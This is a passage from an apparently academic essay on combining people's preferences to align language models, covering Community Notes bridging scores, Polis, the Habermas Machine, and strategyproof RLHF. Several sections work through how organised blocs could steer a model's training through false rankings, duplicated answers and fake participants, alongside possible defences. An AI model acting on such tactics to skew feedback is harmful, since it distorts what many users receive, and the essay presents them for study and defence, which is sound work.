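The partisan note has more supporters and a higher share of helpful ratings, but viewpoint explains much of its support. Its predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for a member of A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for anyone else. Viewpoint explains none of the bridging note's support, so that note's intercept must account for all of it. X would show the bridging note and keep collecting ratings for the partisan one. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) gives the same intuition, that a note gets a large slant and a small intercept if people with different viewpoints vote differently on it.

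The unequal penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. Suppose only members of A have rated it, and they all find it helpful. Their ratings are 0.8 above the baseline, which the model could fit equally well with the slant or the intercept. The fit with the smallest penalty makes the slant five times as large as the intercept, at about 0.67 and 0.13. The intercept is almost the same whether five members of A rated the note or all 55 did. A bloc therefore can't get its favourite note published just by turning out in large numbers, at least while the viewpoints stay as they are.

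### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84 percent of raters had found helpful, the reduction was 22 percent. The 41 percent figure may be too high, because the team used this survey to choose its algorithm. In a new survey four months later, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was 26 percent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

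Democrats in the first survey found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes from baseline methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. In a separate experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts.

Later research mostly supports the accuracy of the notes that X displays. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study by Allen and others in which 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. They also cite evidence that reposts fall by 46 percent after a note appears. However, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that displayed notes increase anger in replies by 13.2 percent and moral outrage by 16.0 percent.

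Many notes arrive too late to stop a post from spreading. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) finds that the median wait for a first note on a health post is 10.4 hours, and that raters take another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. About 88 percent of these notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) finds that notes written later are less likely to succeed.

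Coverage is also uneven. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes and found that X had published 10.85 percent of them. The rate was 27.2 percent for notes about scams, 6.7 percent for immigration, and 6.3 percent for Israel and Gaza. Bridging therefore succeeds most often where the two sides have little to disagree about. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), posts are also less likely to get a published note if their claims are hard to check.

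Small language communities may also have too few raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76 percent of the Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that X would have published 11.68 percent if Greek notes had received as many ratings as other notes. The algorithm itself doesn't seem to disadvantage Greek, but a rule that requires support from both sides is of little use to a community with few raters on either side.

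### Training and grading language models with these ratings

Community Notes has a public record of texts that won support across a divide, which most preference datasets lack. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training models on this record through reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of users would rate a draft note. A program would calculate the draft's intercept from those predictions, and training would make the model more likely to write drafts with high intercepts.

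For the hundred people, such a reward would clearly favour the compromise, d. If everyone rates d as helpful and only A rates a as helpful, d gets an intercept of 0.8 and a gets 0.3. Ordinary reward training, which follows the Borda rule, barely separated the two answers, and adding one copy of a could reverse their order. Adding a copy would have no direct effect on this reward, because people rate answers separately instead of comparing them.

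X already uses a model trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues, who work on the feature at SpaceXAI, describe a system that drafts notes with two versions of the Grok model, one of which has extra training based on what people had found helpful. Other models reject weak drafts, and another deletes submitted notes that are getting poor ratings, sometimes after only three. People's ratings still decide which notes X displays.

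In June 2026 this system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed, while using 22 percent of the ratings. On 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. But volunteers may also stop proposing notes if a program usually writes one before they do. One company's model also now supplies most of the notes that people see.

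Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an independent test with their own AI writer, which submitted 1,614 notes over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI's notes higher. X displayed 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human notes, but the AI could only write about posts that users had already flagged, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher intercepts (0.21 compared with 0.18).

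The AI's notes had an advantage over the human notes of about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale among neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker's fitted curve implies that raters far enough to the right preferred the human notes. Raters also marked the AI's notes as unnecessary more often, frequently because the AI had tried to correct a joke or an opinion. A model can therefore score well on average across the political spectrum and still do badly with people at one end.

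Researchers also use the intercept to score notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) calculates it for each version of notes that an AI and human volunteers revise together, so that readers can compare them with notes written by either alone. All these uses depend on volunteers' ratings, which are growing much more slowly than the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions rose 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35 percent. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3 percent.

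It isn't clear how much this training would help with the contested questions people ask a chatbot. The raters judge whether a short note adds useful context to a post, and most notes make claims that someone can check. A model that learns to write good notes about fake giveaways may not have learned how to discuss disciplining children.

### Polis and group-informed consensus

On Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software places people who vote similarly near each other on a map and divides the map into opinion groups. It can then look for statements with support in every group. The score for a statement s, known as group-informed or group-aware consensus, is

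P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P_k(s),

where P₁(s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group 1 agrees with s, and so on for all k groups. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group entirely withholds its agreement. Huang and colleagues used it to select statements for the Collective Constitutional AI project, where Polis found two groups among the participants.

Suppose Polis puts A in one group and B and C in another. One statement gets votes from 52 members of A and 9 of the others, and a second gets votes from 33 members of A and 27 of the others. The first gets slightly more votes, 61 to 60, but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while the second scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

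Multiplying the groups' levels of support still allows strong support in one group to make up for weaker support in another. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other would score 0.45, beating a statement with 60 percent support in both, which would score 0.36. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) avoids this by scoring a statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group. The statement with 60 percent support in both groups would then win, by 0.60 to 0.50. That project grouped people by demographics such as age, religion and political party, not by their votes on the statements.

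Polis and Community Notes can also be combined. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used bridging methods, including the Community Notes formula with "agree" in place of "helpful". People who already work for peace are probably easier to bring together than the two populations as a whole.

### The Habermas Machine

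The Habermas Machine writes new statements, whereas Polis selects from those that participants have written. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in the journal *Science*. It works with small groups.

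1. Each person writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A reward model predicts how strongly each person would endorse each draft. The system combines these predictions in a simulated vote and shows the group the winning drafts.
4. People write critiques of the statement they have chosen.
5. The language model uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the process of selection starts again.

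The reward model makes a separate prediction for each participant, so the minority's objections remain visible even when a draft pleases the majority. The system gives the group one text, unlike the fair lottery over statements in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, in which small groups in the UK discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and universal childcare. About 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members held more similar views after the discussion, but not after merely reading one another's opinions.

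A preference of 56 percent is a modest lead, but it shows that the system could at least match the human mediators at this task. People's views may have changed because they learned from one another's arguments, or because a fluent summary made their disagreement seem smaller than it was. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the system's statements took account of dissenting opinions and didn't simply appeal to the majority, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The participants also lived in one country and shared a language, so the result may not carry over to communities with less in common.

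Critics mostly accept the measurements but question the purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant consensus to be the target of discussion, and that a system that optimises for it may interfere with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, objective and voting method already contains a view of what discussion is for. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. A good statement can't replace the trust that people may build by arguing face to face.

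A 2026 follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, answers part of this criticism by broadening "common ground" to include a shared description of what the group agrees and disagrees about. People could then vote or negotiate on the remaining disagreements. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on participants' behalf, to reduce the time they spend reading, writing and returning to the discussion. This would let more people take part, but it gives up even more of the human contact that CACM argues for keeping.

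### Where bridging can fail

Bridging may reward bland answers, because an empty sentence is unlikely to offend either side. The Borda rule has a similar weakness. Community Notes is partly protected because raters must find a note helpful, not merely inoffensive. Its threshold of 0.40 also keeps the least objectionable note from winning automatically. A chatbot trained on "agree" votes would lack this protection, since almost everyone can agree that a question is complicated. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* suggests also rewarding drafts that differ in style or explore other framings.

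A true claim can fail a bridging test because it divides people. X published only 9.0 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, a third of the rate for scams, though this doesn't show how many of the unpublished notes were accurate. Leaving false claims unlabeled can also mislead people. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and others in which warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate. The original Birdwatch team accepted the risk of missing good notes because it was more worried about displaying bad ones. That may be reasonable for a label under someone's post, but a model shouldn't become vague about vaccine safety because one side dislikes the evidence. Developers could rely on evidence for factual questions and use bridging only for matters such as tone, emphasis and what people ought to do.

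The scores may also hide a minority's disagreement if it doesn't follow the main divide. Suppose everyone in A and B accepts an answer and everyone in C rejects it. If Community Notes has placed B and C at the same viewpoint, the answer gets an intercept of 0.63 and passes easily. If Polis has put B and C in one group, the answer scores 0.67, well above the 0.36 of the statement with balanced support. If C had its own group, the Polis score would be zero.

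Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence of such a hidden divide in real data. They fitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first number mostly separated left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine had the most extreme values. In a smaller, later set of ratings, adding the second number reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 percent, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3 percent. The second number also helped predict ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes when the researchers estimated raters' positions only from other topics, so it reflects more than an interest in those two subjects.

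X is less likely to publish notes that split raters along this second divide. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that were also least divisive on the second measure and 11.7 percent of the most divisive. Adding a second viewpoint number to the model wouldn't get the unpublished notes displayed under the present rule, because their intercepts stay low with or without it, and some may be less helpful. But it would show that people at one end of the second divide support them. X could then require support across both divides, which would protect more minorities but leave fewer notes to display, or across either one, which would have the opposite effect.

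The program's filter for raters could also exclude C's members. If they keep rejecting notes that everyone else likes, their early ratings will often fail to match the provisional labels, and the program may drop these raters before it assigns the final labels. Alimohammadi and others, whom Andreou and Sirivianos cite, argue that this kind of system pressures minority raters to vote with the majority. They would weight raters by proven reliability instead of agreement. Reliability is easier to establish for factual claims than for questions of value, where there are no known correct answers to check ratings against.

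Finally, there may be no answer that all the communities accept. If everyone rated d unhelpful, and each community approved only its own favourite, none of the four answers would have an intercept above 0.30. X can respond by displaying no note, but a model has to reply. It could explain where the three communities agree and where they don't, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests. This would help someone who wants to understand the dispute, but a caller to the town's helpline would still need to know whether the offices are open on the disputed holiday.

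## When an organised group tries to steer the result

The examples so far assume that people report what they really want. But a community that understands how developers combine everyone's answers may get a result it prefers by reporting something else. Social choice theorists call this manipulation.

### When misreporting pays

Among the hundred people, the Borda rule picks the compromise d with 200 points, and community A's favourite, a, comes second with 195. Suppose all 55 members of A agree to rank d last instead of second. The result then depends on which answer they move up to second place.

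| What A reports | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Points for d | Winner | Utility for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, b, c (honest) | 195 | 160 | 45 | 200 | d | 0.6 |
| a, c, b, d | 195 | 160 | 155 | 90 | a | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 195 | 215 | 100 | 90 | b | 0.1 |

A can safely move c up because c has few other supporters, but moving b up makes b win because B's 30 members already rank it first. So A needs to know roughly how the others will vote, and its members have to follow the same plan.

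The result also depends on how many people join in. One person can't change it, because moving d from second place to last takes away only two points. But if three members of A report a, b, c, d and everyone else is honest, d falls to 194 and a wins. If more than 35 members do the same, b overtakes a, so the plan fails if the whole community follows it.

Other communities can misreport too. Suppose B worries that a will win and ranks it last as a precaution, while A reports a, c, b, d. Each bloc has then ranked c above the answer it wants to defeat, so c wins with 185 points, even though 85 of the hundred people like it least.

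Annotators usually compare pairs instead of ranking everything, but a member of A can do the same thing by choosing c whenever c and d appear together.

Under majority rule, A has no reason to lie, because a already wins every vote. B and C can't change that by lying, since A has 55 votes. A rule can therefore be hard to manipulate and still give one bloc everything. *The Alignment Game* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It models two parties who shape an AI system over repeated rounds of curation and proves that neither can gain by misreporting, but it treats fairness and equal influence as separate problems.

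### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a result about voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their way.

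Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof methods in terms of menus. Once the others have reported, each participant has a menu of results that their own report could bring about. A strategyproof method always gives them their favourite from that menu. The Borda rule fails this test if we treat A as a single participant. A could make any of the four answers win by changing its report, but an honest report gets it d instead of a.

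The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. If a developer picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking, lying is pointless, because a report matters only when its author is picked. But this rule produces a total utility of about 45 among the hundred people, compared with 60 for d.

It also doesn't apply if preferences fit on a line. Suppose everyone names an ideal length for replies and the model uses the median, the length in the middle when the answers are sorted. Someone who wants replies longer than the median can't lengthen them by naming an absurdly high number.

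The theorem also shows only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, not that such situations are common. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, the mathematician Donald Saari proved that the Borda rule minimises the likelihood that strategic voting is useful. That is reassuring about opportunities that arise by chance, but less so when the leading answers are close and a disciplined bloc is looking for a chance to manipulate the result.

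### What one annotator can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for methods that learn each annotator's preferences separately. They assume that a response's value to an annotator is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that annotators can choose as if they had weights other than their own.

One of their examples has two annotators and two features, which we can call detail and courtesy. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about courtesy.

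| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Value to first annotator | Value to second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A method that maximises total value picks x. If the first annotator pretends to dislike courtesy as much as they like detail, x appears to be worth nothing to them. The method then picks y, and the value the first annotator actually receives rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

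MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, has the same weakness because it favours whichever group appears to be doing worst. In the hundred-person example, group A could claim that the compromise d is worth nothing to it. The maximin policy would then give answer a about 38 percent of the time, d 58 percent and c 4 percent. A's real utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.73, while B's and C's would fall to 0.38.

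In the worst case, a single annotator can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose a method adds up the preferences of a hundred annotators and lets each one count for up to 100 points. Ninety-nine of them value option x one point more than option y. The last annotator prefers y by only 0.01 points but reports the full 100. The method picks y, so the group loses 99 points of real benefit to gain 0.01. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction, the annotator gets y chosen by claiming to care intensely about a feature that y has in abundance but nobody values.

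An annotator can exaggerate a preference without stating a number. The usual formula treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so choosing consistently may be enough. One person can exaggerate much less in ordinary pooled training, because each choice counts the same whoever makes it.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible total welfare, or 1 percent with a hundred annotators.

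The proof treats the training problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, along with Gibbard's later result for rules that use chance. In its hardest case, an extreme version of the hundred-person example, each person has a different favourite worth 1, but they all share a second choice worth almost 1. A rule that follows one person, even a random one, never picks the shared second choice, so it produces a total welfare of about 1 when that choice would have produced nearly 100.

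Losses look much smaller on real data. In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, following a random person lost 16 to 42 percent of welfare. When people chose very consistently, this method also spread welfare more evenly than the others they compared.

Another method is also strategyproof under the same weighted-sum assumption. It holds a separate vote on each choice between two responses, so nobody can gain on one question by lying about another. Ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof too under the conditions that make it equivalent to following a random person, as long as annotators choose consistently.

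The apparent contradiction with the Borda example comes from a difference in how strongly developers optimise the model. Suppose the model receives two of the four answers at random and picks each as often as the scores predict. Each answer's overall frequency is then proportional to its Borda points. A's average utility is 0.55 if it is honest, but 0.44 if it reports a, c, b, d, because the model then picks d much less often and c more often. Strong optimisation gives blocs a reason to lie, because if the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, the same false ranking raises A's utility from 0.6 to 1.

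### Using medians to limit exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that makes lying nearly useless under stricter assumptions.

1. It estimates each annotator's feature weights from that person's own comparisons, along with a range of weights that would also fit the data.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across all annotators.
3. The ranges allow many possible medians, so it scores each policy using the medians that are least favourable to it.
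4. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

Suppose five annotators give formality weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the last annotator reports 300 instead of 3, the average jumps to 60 but the median stays at 1. That annotator could move the median only by reporting a weight below 1, which would make the model less formal.

The method needs the features to be independent, meaning a model can be as detailed as possible at any level of courtesy. If more detail always means less courtesy, an annotator can again gain on one feature by misreporting the other.

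Even when the features are independent, annotators can sometimes gain by lying because of errors in estimating people's weights. The limit on this gain halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons. Those comparisons must also cover every feature well, because a false report could push the model in any direction.

Adding annotators reduces one part of the possible welfare loss but increases another, which comes from estimation errors. If the number of annotators doubled, each would need to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant. The median annotator in Community Alignment made only 67 comparisons, so this requirement could be a serious obstacle for a large and varied group.

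### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues' proportional method limits how far a group can raise the frequency of its favourite by lying, though they don't try to make lying useless. If the group's true share is w, its favourite can never make up more than (1 + w)/2 of the answers, even when the group misreports. For C, with 15 percent of the people, the limit is 57.5 percent.

A tighter limit usually follows from the ceilings on each answer's support, which determine the answers' probabilities. Call the ceiling of the group's favourite u. However the group misreports, the other groups still rank their own favourites first, so the other answers' ceilings add up to at least 1 − w. The group's favourite can therefore appear at most

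u / (u + 1 − w)

of the time. This is 15 percent for C and 55 percent for A.

In this example, A can't even reach 55 percent. Its best false report is a, c, b, d, which raises the frequency of a from 38 to 48 percent. But it also makes d rarer, so A's utility falls slightly, from 0.586 to 0.583. If d were a worse compromise, the false report would raise A's utility. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits how over-represented a group can become but doesn't remove each person's reason to misreport.

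In a test with film rankings, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and by 1.2 points under Nash learning. With one version of the proportional method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

### Near-copies and false participants

A bloc can also get its way without anyone misreporting a preference. Adding one reworded copy of option *a* was enough to make it win under the Borda rule. State-coordinated news has a similar advantage in pretraining text when many outlets repeat the same script. A bloc could also enrol people who don't exist, or have the same person counted many times.

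How much a group gains by adding false participants depends on the voting rule. If A adds six false members who rank the answers as A does, a overtakes d under the Borda rule. C would need 71 false members for c to beat a in a majority vote. Under proportional representation, every false participant helps a little. If C doubles its numbers from 15 to 30, its share of the answers rises from 15 to 26 percent. Under the maximin rule, a group's size doesn't matter, so extra members don't help, but inventing one very dissatisfied group might. Under bridging, a bloc gains little by turning out in large numbers, but it does gain if some of its participants pose as members of the other side.

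A strategyproof method, in which nobody gains by lying about their preferences, can still be manipulated with false participants. When a developer follows a randomly chosen person, for example, a bloc with twice as many names is twice as likely to be chosen. The limit in the proportional method has the same weakness, because false participants inflate the group's apparent share.

### What defences cost honest minorities

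No single defence works against all three tactics.

| Defence | Misreporting | Near-copies | False participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each group's weight | Limits the effect | No protection | Works if they are in the same group |
| Discount for near-copies | No protection | Works if the similarity measure is good | No protection |
| Verified random sample | Makes coordination harder | No protection | Strong protection |
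| Median of people's weights | Limits exaggeration | No direct protection | Works while they are too few to move the median |

Capping each community's weight can help a minority. Suppose each community among the hundred people can count for at most 30 people, which gives A and B 40 percent of the total weight each and C 20 percent. If everyone is honest, d wins comfortably. If A reports the ranking a, c, b, d, its plan backfires and b wins.

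But developers first have to identify the groups. If they group people who vote alike, a close-knit minority may look like an organised campaign. A large bloc whose members differ on other questions may be split across several groups and avoid the cap. Letting votes determine the groups also gives people a new reason to misreport. The strategyproof methods of Wojtowicz and colleagues require that people's weights not depend on their reports.

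The same difficulty affects tests of annotators' reliability. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users a stronger and a weaker model's replies to the same prompt, then filtering and weighting their feedback according to which reply they prefer. This should catch careless clicking. But if the stronger model writes poorly in a user's dialect, that user may have good reason to prefer the weaker model's reply. A strategic bloc could also answer these comparisons honestly and misreport only on contested questions.

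Discounting near-copies can hurt a minority even if the similarity measure doesn't mistake its answer for another group's. A small language may have several versions of the same few texts, and a strict filter could remove much of the text available in that language.

A verified random sample is the best protection against false participants, because volunteers can't enrol themselves and a bloc can't easily predict which of its members will be chosen. But a random sample of a hundred people has about a 13 percent chance of including nobody from a community that makes up 2 percent of the population. To reduce that risk, developers can invite extra people from small communities and adjust the weight of their answers afterwards. Verification may still exclude refugees without documents, or dissidents who are afraid to give their names.

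Using the median can leave a minority with no influence, even if it cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 85 people slightly dislike religious language, with a weight of −0.1, and 15 value it highly, with a weight of 1. The average weight is positive, at 0.065, but the median is −0.1, the same as if the 15 hadn't taken part. The median limits the influence of people who exaggerate, but also of people who really do feel strongly.

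Before using a method, developers could also search for lies that would benefit the people telling them. An and Du describe a similar approach in auction design, where researchers train an auction's rules while penalising the largest gain from lying that a program can find. They warn that a weak search underestimates this gain, so an auction that seems safe in training may fail against a more determined bidder.

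### When organising is legitimate

A language community that collects text so that models can serve it is also a coalition trying to influence the result, but few people would object. *In Praise of Manipulation* (2007), by the political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, goes further and argues that supporters of democracy shouldn't worry about strategic voting either. In response to the objection that manipulation is insincere, it distinguishes sincere from insincere manipulation and shows that a familiar class of voting rules is immune to the insincere kind.

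Someone whose favourite can't win may vote for an acceptable alternative because they want it to win, but when A's members rank c second, they are supporting an answer they hope will lose.

The second objection in *In Praise of Manipulation*, about transparency, seems stronger for preference data than for elections. Voters know that an election is a contest, and parties and polls help them work out what others will do. Most annotators work alone and don't know how developers will combine their answers, so they can't counter a bloc that does know.

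Honest reporting is a good first test of whether organising is legitimate. It rules out false participants and false rankings, but allows a community to collect genuine text and encourage people to take part. Encouraging participation can still distort the result. If all 30 members of B volunteer as annotators but only 20 of the other 70 people do, B supplies 60 percent of the feedback, even if every answer is honest. B has done nothing wrong, and developers can correct the imbalance by reducing B's weight to 30 percent, its share of the population.

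Openness also lets other people check a contribution and respond to it. When many outlets print the same government script under their own names, readers can't tell that it comes from one source. But it would be unfair to demand a membership list from a persecuted religious group. The group could instead disclose that it organised the contribution and ask a trusted organisation to confirm how many people took part.

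Whether a group supplies more than its share of the text matters mainly on contested questions. A model needs a certain amount of text to write a language well, however few people speak it. If speakers of a language are 2 percent of users and supply 5 percent of the text, the model may simply write that language with better grammar. The imbalance becomes a problem if those texts all take one side in a border dispute and the model starts repeating that side's view to everyone.

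A community can pass all three tests and still treat some of its members unfairly. Whoever collects the text decides whose writing represents the community. If they leave out younger writers or religious dissenters, a project meant to protect the community from a larger bloc may give one faction control over how the model represents the whole community.

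## Who should count, and what authority an aggregate has

Suppose all hundred participants are real and vote honestly, and the developers train a model that always gives answer a. The 15 members of community C, who like that answer least, can accept the count of 55 to 45 and still ask why 55 strangers should decide what the model tells their children. They want a reason to go along with the result, which a count of preferences doesn't provide.

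The usual reason takes four steps:

1. Reasonable people disagree about values, and evidence and argument alone won't end their disagreement.
2. No person or bloc therefore has the standing to settle these questions for everyone else.
3. A fair procedure can give its result an authority that none of the people taking part has alone.
4. Developers should therefore choose a shared model's values through such a procedure.

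### Which disagreements are reasonable

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, gives an influential version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thinks developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Each of the main Western theories either has implications that most people find hard to accept or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it.

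Suppose two parents both favour smacking children, one because they think it improves behaviour and the other because they believe parents have a right to decide. Good evidence that smacking doesn't work could change the first parent's mind but need not change the second's. A developer who polls both parents and counts two votes for smacking has combined a factual belief that may be mistaken with a value judgement.

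Voting can help with factual questions too. Conitzer and colleagues expect feedback from a wide range of people to be more accurate, and the classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, and if they all copy one newspaper, they are no more reliable than the newspaper. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that the same theorem could apply to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, so people who defend voting because they doubt that moral questions have correct answers can't easily rely on it.

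People can also agree about morality and still be wrong. A fair vote among the free men of a slave-owning society might well have endorsed slavery. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality because people today may be making errors just as serious. A fair procedure can therefore give people a reason to accept a result for now, but not a reason to believe it is right.

### Whether a model imposes values on its users

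A bloc that decides for other people without the standing to do so must wrong them in some way. Steingrüber and Baum consider an AI assistant that refuses to order meat because of the values its developers chose. The developers have restricted what users can do without commanding them to do anything, so the possible wrong is coercion.

Whether it is coercion depends on the alternatives. A vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers, because they can buy meat elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that even developers who take their values from experts could avoid coercing anyone if users can easily switch to a model with different values. This weakens the case for voting considerably, though less than it first appears. Nearly all of the 21 leading models that Zhang and colleagues compared leaned the same way in English, so switching between them would have given a traditional user little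 choice. A caller to the town's helpline can't switch at all. Developers can also wrong people without coercing them. If a parent asks about smacking and gets a one-sided answer, the developers may have decided the parent's view without restricting what the parent can do.

Developers might also reply that they can choose responsibly without being certain. One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under every moral view, weighting the scores by how likely each view is to be true, and choosing the option with the highest total. Suppose a developer gives a 60 percent chance to the view that refusing a request is slightly wrong (−1) and a 40 percent chance to the view that helping is gravely wrong (−10). Refusing scores −0.6 and helping scores −4, so the model should refuse. Steingrüber and Baum think such a method might justify experts' choices. Gabriel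 objects that a developer would still have to convince people who assign different probabilities, which brings back the original disagreement.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling put more weight on justification than on coercion. They argue that two popular targets for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give a system too little guidance when it affects several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to those people. They think developers should instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes. This seems to imply that even a sensible principle is not fully justified if a company chose it alone.

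### What a fair procedure adds

A vote gives each person an equal say, and under majority rule more people live by rules they have endorsed. Gabriel adds that voting can make a principle legitimate as well as justified, because people have accepted it, not just been given good reasons to. Members of C who are outvoted once can at least say that their preferences counted as much as anyone's.

This reply is less convincing if C loses every vote, or if its members never took part. It also depends on the vote deciding something, but developers have kept the final say in their public consultations.

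Conitzer and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that social choice theory should guide whom developers ask, what kind of feedback they collect and how they combine it. They expect this to produce fairer systems with fewer blind spots and wider public support, but they don't claim that an aggregate is morally binding. They say developers would ideally consider the preferences of everyone a system affects. They leave open whether democratic norms such as equal votes should apply, since some annotators have more experience and some merely follow others.

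Equal votes may also be unfair when people have different amounts at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that claims should be respected in proportion to their strength. If the disputed question affects C's members far more than anyone else, they might deserve two votes each, and d would then beat a by 60 to 55. But someone must judge how strong each claim is, and every community has a reason to exaggerate its own.

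According to a summary by the research group MINT, Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourced judgments, RLHF and constitutions all fail to justify a model's answers on morally controversial questions. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for building values into a model, not for choosing them. A company could train a model on a constitution in the same way whether it wrote the constitution after a referendum or after consulting three philosophers.

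The distinction between techniques and values is useful, but the two aren't fully separate. Even if the hundred people voted to be governed by majority rule, ordinary reward training would apply the Borda rule to their comparisons and could favour d instead of a. A developer who wants to respect a vote has to check that training hasn't changed the result.

### When preferences are a poor guide

Some preferences seem to deserve no weight. Gabriel gives three kinds of case:

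- People may be hostile. Suppose A's members rank c last because they want to see C humiliated, not because the answer affects them. The Borda rule counts that ranking like any other.
- People may be uninformed about what their choice will lead to.
- People may have adapted to hardship. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may come to want very little. If girls in a community never expect to go to university, their feedback may favour a model that doesn't mention it.

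One remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. This could correct many mistakes, but an informed person can still be cruel. Someone must also decide which preferences need correcting, and Conitzer and colleagues worry that a developer could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A developer who dislikes C's religion could easily describe its members' wishes as the product of oppression.

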